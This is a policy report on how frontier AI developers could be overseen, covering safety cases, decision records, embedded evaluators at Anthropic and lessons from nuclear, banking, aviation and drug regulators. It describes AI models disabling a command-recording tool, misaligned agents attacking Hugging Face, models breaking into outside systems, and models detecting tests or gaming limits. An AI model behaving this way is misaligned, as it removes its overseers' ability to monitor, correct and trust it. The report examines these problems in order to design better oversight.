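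The people who decide all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had often requested more data before a final review, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OpenAI's voluntary review also goes further than its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", where there is a risk that a model will get round human oversight. OpenAI could therefore drop part of its internal review without changing the framework.

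A safety case would give such a review a clearer structure and state in advance what evidence should change the decision. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the example model, the main claim might be that staff can use it without serious damage to the company's systems. This could rest partly on a claim that staff will know within ten minutes if the model disables a monitoring tool. Testers could check this by disabling tools on purpose. If an engineer took a day to notice that the model had switched off its command recorder in July, the ten-minute claim was false, and the company would have to repair its argument or restrict the model.

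*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training a model in isolation therefore gives little evidence that the model can safely edit the company's software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

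Safety cases for AI are still immature. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. A company could also write a long, persuasive safety case based on weak evidence, so an overseer would learn more by testing two or three important claims than by checking that every section is complete.

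### How much of the research does AI do?

An overseer should also know how much a model contributes to building the next one. If AI does most of the research, development may speed up and fewer people may understand the result. The most obvious measure, the share of code that AI writes, is a poor one because AI might write 90% of a company's code while people still choose every experiment and check every change.

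More useful measures would include the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, the share of changes that no person reviews, and the time between an idea and a finished experiment. An overseer could ask for these figures every month and demand a new safety review if either share rose sharply or the time fell sharply. The measures would still need careful definitions, since a company could divide one large task into fifty easy ones.

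The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines an OpenAI policy proposal that would make CAISI, the government's testing centre, responsible for measuring recursive self-improvement. The institute warns that the proposal's duties form a sequence, in which the main requirements depend on earlier work. For example, a rule that a model must pass a test before release is only as strong as the evaluator's ability to run the test. A rule about AI research would have the same limitation, so officials would need to agree on the measures before attaching consequences to them.

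### A record of each decision

Even good evidence may have no effect if nobody is responsible for acting on it. In their October 2026 paper *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person own each major decision and that the company write a record of each decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse it. Someone would later add what happened.

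For the example model, the June record might include a security engineer's warning that the model could disable the recording tool. The head of research might have approved staff use anyway, reasoning that the company could withdraw access within minutes. After the July fault, a reviewer could see that someone had predicted it and ask whether the head of research had answered the warning in writing.

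A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so the records would also cover earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A supervisor would read the full records. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible but not those who had objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. Each AI agent would need a similar entry, with a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

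Naming individuals could make managers timid or make one person a scapegoat for the whole company's failure. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out well. Otherwise managers might behave like surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to protect their record. Records also take time to complete, and if a company required one for every small change, staff would soon fill them in without thinking. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

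### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish two durations for every new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and one team needs 150 days to review each. The team starts its second review 30 days late and its third 60 days late. It starts the fifth 120 days late, on the day the sixth model is ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". Hiring a second team would not help if the reviewers needed answers about one model before they could judge the next.

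The clocks measure pressure on the reviewers, not safety, so a review that takes longer than training is not necessarily a bad sign, and a short review may be excellent. The paper therefore also proposes that companies publish, in advance, which checks they must finish before taking the next major step. If the company in the example above had promised to resolve all serious findings about one model before starting to train another, it would have had to pause within the first two generations.

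The proposal's main strength is that a company can publish both clocks without waiting for rivals or a new law, and without revealing how its models work. But the company could start the building clock late or choose a very narrow review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor with access to the original logs eventually keep the clocks. They also suggest recording how long it takes to understand a warning sign, which was about two months in the Hugging Face incident.

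### Limits of the evidence

There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Officials can count alerts, tests and unresolved findings, but a company with many alerts may have better monitoring than one with few. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how a model is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Checking the process is more practical than waiting for a perfect safety score, though a company could follow every step and still build a dangerous model. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so reviewers should compare test results with records of ordinary use.

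Much of the best evidence is also commercially valuable. Training methods, test results and plans for future models could help a competitor, and records of a model's weaknesses could help a criminal. Wills does not think the risk of leaks outweighs the case for supervision. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, which is one reason to place evaluators inside developers. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle confidential material, but building secure facilities and finding qualified staff would take time.

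The company will usually know better than the overseer which records matter. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should report safety-critical information to government and others because developers have the best access to it. Developers also have the most to lose from reporting it. An overseer can reduce this problem by choosing its own samples, asking for the original data behind a few important claims, and comparing the company's account with computing records and reports from employees. These methods work much better when the overseer already knows which models exist and what the company uses them for.

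## What do evaluators placed inside AI companies do?

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside an AI developer, with access close to an employee's. Developers had previously let outsiders in, usually for a few weeks and a single task. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators ongoing access of this kind, whether or not its rivals did the same.

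### Amodei's promise and OpenAI's response

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building new AI. The second was his worry about the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that agents as misaligned as those in the attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of them might be able to take over computers across the internet.

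Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has done this, so the first step of his plan was to place evaluators inside companies. The next steps were agreed limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check that a company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. He asked governments to require the same of every frontier developer.

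An incident helped produce a standing arrangement, much as the Three Mile Island accident led the nuclear industry to set up its safety institute.

OpenAI's response was warm but less specific. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both reacted favourably to the essay. OpenAI then signed the White House Accord, which asks for an external auditor or evaluator, something a company could provide without giving anyone a permanent desk. In October, METR, a non-profit evaluator, announced in its *Updates* that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Each exercise gave outsiders a close but temporary look at one subject.

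Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could suit a company in that position. But embedded evaluators would be useful even if Amodei's motives were mixed, as long as they had enough access and could report what they found.

### METR, SecureBio and Accenture

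METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

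METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had also planned to bring METR in after its models broke into outside systems. That review would have covered particular incidents, while the October arrangement lets the team look for problems that nobody has reported.

The consulting firm Accenture came in a month before METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, drawing on Accenture's knowledge of how large organisations use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, a combined average of at least $400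 million a year. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, has a narrower role. It had earlier helped design tests for Mythos Preview, according to the online profile *SecureBio*. One test measured whether the model could design pieces of viral DNA that would get past the checks of companies selling synthetic DNA. Anthropic is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

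### What evaluators may see and whom they may question

In its description of the Accenture partnership, Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to employees. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

In July, the model in the earlier example switched off a tool that was recording its commands. An outside tester who arrived in September would get the current version of the model and perhaps a summary of known faults. An embedded evaluator might read about the fault in a staff discussion on 10 July. She could ask the engineer what happened, look in the training records for earlier cases, and find out who decided to let the model change the tool. If a manager told her the fault was trivial, she could ask someone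 else.

Much of what an embedded evaluator sees depends on staff habits that no contract fully controls. Staff may move a difficult conversation to a channel the evaluator cannot read, or stop writing things down. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Two companies could therefore both advertise employee-like access and mean quite different things by it.

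Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter, EconoTimes reports.

### What they may publish

The terms on publication changed within a few weeks, but a review that METR published on 20 October still followed the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, without the access Anthropic had just announced.

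Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions under the new terms. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) likewise describes evaluators as free to publish, with limited exceptions for sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the first results from the deeper access. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

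METR kept the right to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It also kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used the second right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than an edited report that looks complete. But they still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR says much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

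Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research would undermine a plan to slow the race. But the same information is also worth a lot of money, and under these terms Anthropic decides what to remove. A government body that received the full text could at least check whether the company had removed material fairly.

### The first findings

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements can both be right, because a warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before they become dangerous.

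METR thus disagreed publicly with its host within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, on a subject that matters a great deal to the company. This counts against the suspicion that METR would endorse whatever it found. But METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before its staff worked there. In a May review of an earlier report on the same subject, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR needed some private material for that review, but far less access than an employee has.

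The deeper access let METR form its own view of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, instead of only reviewing the company's assessment. It is harder to establish whether that view is correct. Before these findings came out, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety was premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on them. Cotra concludes that developers should make the evidence itself public, because a field cannot develop standards from private judgements. The November redactions show that even a cooperative company is far from doing that.

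### Six days to investigate Hugging Face

Most outside evaluation is shorter and begins when a company asks for it. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR had six days to investigate, with restrictions on what it could do. Its "brief independent investigation" covers how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The findings are useful, and the public would have known much less without them. But six days is little time to find out why the company missed the warning signs, or whether managers had discouraged staff from pursuing them.

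An embedded team would not have to spend the first days of an investigation learning which systems exist and who runs them. It could also compare the period before an incident with normal operations.

Short visits also have advantages. Visiting evaluators bring a fresh perspective and have less time to befriend staff, and a company can admit them for one task without exposing everything else. An embedded team could invite them to test its long-held conclusions.

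### The case for relying on third parties

Supporters of third-party oversight want the US government to build on these arrangements. Evaluators would keep a permanent presence at each frontier developer, reading internal discussions, examining logs and asking to see executives. When something went wrong, the government could send the same organisations to investigate and report. Supporters think that without this system, an alarmed official would use whatever power was most readily available, as happened with export controls in June.

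The argument for these evaluators rests partly on skill. The government has some capable testers, but too few, and CAISI sits in a department with difficult politics. Evaluators already know how frontier developers work. Staff also trust them more than they would a team from an intelligence agency, so they are likely to tell them more.

An outside organisation also has the advantage of being independent of any one department. Several parts of the administration want control of AI policy. If the government builds expertise in one office and another office wins control, that expertise may go to waste. An outside organisation could work for whichever office won.

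There is also a libertarian argument for using a private organisation. An evaluator who reads a company's private messages intrudes on it deeply, and a government that did this directly could use what it learned to reward friends and punish enemies. A private organisation would instead inform officials, who would then have to decide separately whether to act. The White House could start the scheme by telling companies that it expected them to cooperate, and Congress could turn it into law later.

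These are good reasons to use third parties, but weaker reasons to rely on them alone. The government still needs its own experts to understand the evaluators' reports and notice when they are wrong. The distance from the state is also fragile if cooperation depends on a phone call from the White House, because companies would then be responding to the same unwritten pressure that critics disliked in the release of GPT-5.6.

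### Money and access

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it, but concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". METR comes closer to the ideal than Accenture does. It is funded mainly by donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models for its research, so a developer that took offence could make that research much harder.

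Accenture has a bigger conflict of interest. Anthropic had earlier announced a commercial partnership in which the two companies would form a joint business group to sell AI services, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner, but a report that frightened Claude's customers would hurt a business that Accenture had spent heavily to build.

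The company can also end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes firmly that it is not, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors the way Anthropic can remove METR.

Restricting access openly would be embarrassing for the company, and METR could tell the public. A gradual restriction would be harder to spot, for example if the company moved an important project to a system the evaluators could not use. A legal right of access would solve much of this problem, and Amodei now wants one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, separate from the requirement for testing and auditing.

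### Too few evaluators, and too close

METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, leaving nobody for research or for investigating incidents. The new donations will help, but trained people are scarcer than money. *The situation we are in* quotes a message from someone at METR who says that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, and that they struggle to build tests fast enough, to read all the safety claims that developers publish, and to carry out the assessments that companies and governments request.

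Relying on one small organisation also concentrates mistakes, because if METR overlooked a type of risk at Anthropic, it would probably overlook it everywhere else. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would also hold secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security.

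Evaluators' closeness to the companies may be the hardest problem to fix. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as compromised, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

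The same ties are part of the case for using METR, since they help explain why staff talk to its evaluators. Governments could rotate evaluators between companies and pay for several competing organisations. Supporters expect evaluators to become tougher once the law guarantees their access, because they would no longer need to stay welcome. That seems right about the incentives, but guaranteed access would not stop an evaluator from going easy on a friend.

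### Warnings without authority

None of the tasks Anthropic lists for embedded evaluators includes stopping anything. In the July example, the evaluator could recommend that managers cut off the model's access to the company's software until someone had explained the fault. If they disagreed, the model would keep working, and she could publish her conclusion, perhaps without the evidence behind it.

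Publication can still have an effect, because customers, investors and the company's own staff read what evaluators write. It works slowly compared with a training run, and works best when the evidence is public. Letting evaluators report directly to a government official would be faster, but the official would need suitable powers to act on the reports.

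## How do nuclear, banking, aviation and drug regulators keep watch?

The evaluators inside Anthropic can see a great deal but have no power to stop anything. Public regulators in nuclear power, banking, aviation and medicine have legal rights to information and the authority to act on it. They have had decades to work out what to check and how often, and their routines differ considerably between industries.

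### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. In January 2026 there were 55 plants with 94 reactors (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). On an ordinary day, a resident might read the control room's logbook, watch a repair to an important system and ask workers whether anything worries them. Residents also hear complaints from employees and give the agency its first assessment of any incident. To protect their independence, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socialising with its staff.

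The NRC's resident inspector programme is older than the Three Mile Island accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts that the NRC's predecessor started a trial in 1974 and that the NRC sent 20 inspectors to live near plants in 1978. The accident in March 1979 at first slowed the programme. By the end of that September the NRC had only 40 of a planned 49 residents in place, partly because it had diverted staff to Three Mile Island. The programme then grew quickly, because the NRC had already tried the idea, and covered every operating plant by 1981.

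Resident inspectors work within a wider system that began in 2000. Every three months, each plant sends the NRC a set of performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The NRC's *ROP Framework* says the agency grades each indicator green, white, yellow or red, in order of declining safety, using numerical boundaries known in advance. The indicator for a plant's public warning system, for example, turns white when reliability drops below 94% and yellow below 90%. Other indicators estimate how much equipment faults have added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. These turn white at an added chance of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

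Inspectors check the plants' figures and examine what the figures don't cover. The NRC grades their findings by colour too, then reviews each plant every quarter. If a plant's performance declines, the NRC escalates its response through five levels, from extra inspections to an order or the suspension of the plant's licence. It mostly reserves fines for conduct such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers who raise concerns.

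On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted to cut routine inspection. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes the cut to better industry performance, new technology, and instructions from Congress and the president. Together with related changes, the vote reduces routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets out the evidence. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. Inspectors made 972 findings in ten years when checking how well plants identify and fix their own problems. Only 12 were rated white, and the large teams that visit every two years found none of those 12. Resident inspectors will take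 over most of those teams' work.

The same paper concedes that without large teams the NRC may miss some hidden faults and notice early signs of decline more slowly. The plants also achieved their good record with about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so that record cannot show how they will perform with 1,245.

Other parts of the system are shrinking as well. The NRC has led mock attacks on plants to test their guards, but by 2028 the plants will lead these drills while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)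 questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of all its changes on safety. A standing regulator can lose support in years without a crisis, much as Coffee expects crisis laws to weaken once the public loses interest.

### The largest banks

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each of the eight largest US banking groups. In 2014 each team had 15 to 20 people. The banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business, risks and internal controls, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading these. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter.

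The teams also talk regularly to everyone from directors to specialists. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who described the method in 2015, give the example of a supervisor asking how a manager got comfortable with a particular decision. The answer, which a standard report would not capture, may reveal that nobody had thought about the risk.

A team that studies one bank for years may come to accept its habits as normal. Horizontal reviews help correct this. Specialists examine one subject, such as cybersecurity, at several banks at once, so a weak practice stands out when the other banks do better. The method could work at AI developers even without an agreed standard of safety. If four companies investigate a serious alert within an hour and a fifth takes two days, an official can ask the fifth why it is slower. But comparison does not help when every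 firm makes the same mistake, as banks did with mortgage-related assets before 2008.

Stress tests estimate how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. The 2025 test covered 22 banks and assumed unemployment of 10% and a one-third fall in house prices. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-adjusted assets, and the test projects a fall to 9%. The bank must then hold an extra buffer equal to the three-point fall plus a year's planned dividends. If the dividends are 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. With the basic minimum of 4.5%, the total requirement is 8%, before any surcharge for the bank's size.

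A known formula turns the stress test's forecast into a requirement. But the test covers only the disasters its designers imagine. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI model misbehave.

Bank supervisors can also impose restrictions that fall well short of closing a bank. After a scandal over fake accounts at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing between 2018 and 2025. A similar order could freeze the computing power an AI developer uses for internal research until the developer repairs its monitoring.

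The Federal Reserve is also reducing its supervision. In late 2025 it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures, and planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft before it carries passengers. Oversight continues while the aircraft is in service. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of confirming them, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. Engineers also share a numerical standard that a failure that would probably destroy a large airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault should be able to cause such a failure.

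The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The manufacturer continues to pay them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these delegates at the company.

Boeing gave the MAX new software, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing raised the distance the software could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation, and important FAA specialists did not learn of the change. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered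 the result catastrophic. The FAA had also agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Delegation had made it harder for bad news to reach the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who responded reported possible undue pressure. But the FAA also made bad decisions itself. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so. For months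 before the grounding, the FAA had the evidence, an agreed measure of risk and the power to act.

In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could serve as a delegate and banned companies from interfering with delegates' work. After a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited production of the model to 38 a month. It raised the limit in October 2025.

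An AI regulator would be strongly tempted to delegate assessment work to a developer's employees, because they usually understand its new models best. The MAX case suggests that these delegates need a way to report directly to the regulator, and that the regulator needs to hear about every significant change since its last assessment. A developer that gives a tested model new tools or broader permissions is doing something similar to what Boeing did when it strengthened MCAS after the FAA's specialists had considered a weaker version.

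### Drugs and medical devices

A drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people. The agency then has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trials later if they look too dangerous. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. The second tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and the third on several hundred to several thousand. During the trials, the company must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. After the trials, the company submits its evidence, and the FDA decides whether to allow sales.

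Carpenter and Ezell point out that under this kind of approval regulation, most of the expense comes from the trials, not from the FDA's decision. The FDA's veto also affects how companies behave between applications. A company with other drugs in development wants the regulator to trust it, because a good reputation can make later approvals faster and more likely.

Drug trials cannot reveal every danger. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 cases should appear. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, inspects factories and often requires further studies. It can change a drug's warnings or remove it from sale.

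Oversight of drugs is weaker after approval than before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies five years later. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. An AI regulator that approved a model in return for promises of later testing would probably have the same problem, and the model might be obsolete before the tests were finished.

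Medical devices that use AI raise a further problem because their makers often want to update them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Reviewing every update would be slow, but without any review a device could drift far from the version the FDA assessed. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

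Suppose a device detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its plan might let the company retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals, as long as each version finds at least 95% of the cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company would need a new review if it wanted the device to detect tumours as well.

Frontier developers could use similar plans for internal models. A plan might allow further training to improve a model's writing, as long as its scores on tests of dangerous abilities stayed below a set level, but require a review before the model could edit training code. This would address a gap Kwon and Casper found in current AI rules, which usually let the company decide which changes matter. Rost considers such plans the most transferable feature he studied. He notes that companies already attempt something similar in their voluntary safety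 policies, but nobody outside the company enforces them.

### The four regimes compared

| | Nuclear plants (NRC) | Largest banks (Federal Reserve) | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs and devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information received | Direct observation, plant records, performance indicators | Internal reports, meetings, stress-test data | Designs, test results, reports of failures | Trial data, factory inspections, reports of side effects |
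| Frequency | Daily on site; indicators every quarter | Daily to quarterly reports; yearly stress tests | Throughout design approval, then as faults appear | At each stage of trials, then as reports arrive |
| Staff per firm | At least two residents per plant, with many more staff elsewhere | 15 to 20 on each dedicated team in 2014 | A few dozen for Boeing before the MAX crashes, plus about 1,500 delegates | Teams review products, not companies |
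| Power to stop | Suspend a licence | Ban a practice or limit growth | Refuse a certificate or ground a fleet | Halt a trial, refuse approval or withdraw a product |
| Funding | About 85% from fees on licence holders | The Federal Reserve's own income, with charges on large banks | Mostly taxes, including those on air travel | Fees from companies and general taxation |
| Agreed measure of risk | Yearly chance of core damage | Capital left after a severe recession | Chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour | Rates of harm and benefit in patients |

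The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in for AI because there is no agreed measure of its safety. Nuclear, banking, aviation and drug regulators can each compare a company's result with a number that specialists broadly accept, even if the number is sometimes wrong.

Drugs and aircraft have a natural checkpoint before sale, when the regulator has the most influence, while nuclear plants and banks can get into trouble on any day. Frontier AI has a similar checkpoint before release but can also get into trouble at any time afterward or before, so an approval like the FDA's would cover only part of the danger.

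### When does approval work?

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that help the FDA's system work, and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The regulator must be able to say what the product is and who makes it. It must also have tests that measure the risk, and be able to see whether companies are running those tests and developing products only with permission.

A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is much harder to define as a product. A developer can train it further, and a customer can connect it to new tools, either of which may change what it can do. Regulators must then decide whether it is a new product and whether old test results still apply. An unreleased AI model can also be more dangerous than a failed drug, which usually does no harm once it is shelved, because someone could steal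 the model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should cover large training runs and data centres as well as sales.

The tests are a bigger obstacle. Drug regulators often know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the serious harms in advance or reliably estimate how likely each one is. Officials could still use a veto to delay a dangerous release, but they would have much poorer evidence than the FDA has.

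AI development is easier to observe as long as frontier training needs huge data centres. A developer could move to a country with laxer rules, but strict rules in one country do not always lead others to lower their standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States and later moved towards the American approach.

They do not conclude that approval could never work for AI. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and simpler rules on registration and reporting could help AI regulators learn in the same way. But they acknowledge that the worst harms might happen before regulators learning gradually have learned enough. An early power to halt a particular training run, like the FDA's power to halt a trial, might be a sensible addition because officials would not have to certify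 that every other run is safe.

### When borrowed methods stop working

Rost's April 2026 paper compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the FDA's device rules, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. It also considers nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Rost is interested in opacity, meaning whatever prevents an overseer from seeing what it needs to. In the simplest case, a company keeps information secret, and a law can force disclosure. Disclosure helps much less if a model detects tests and changes its behaviour, or if a company writes, runs and interprets all its own checks.

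He identifies five useful features of existing arrangements and a point at which each stops working:

- Plans for approved changes fail if a model can game the limits they set.
- Public testing tools, such as those from Britain's AI Security Institute, fail if the model recognises the tests and adapts to them.
- Having several levels of regulator does not help if none of them can verify the facts better than the others.
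- Compulsory incident reports fail if the organisation that reports is also the one under scrutiny.
- The IAEA's inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

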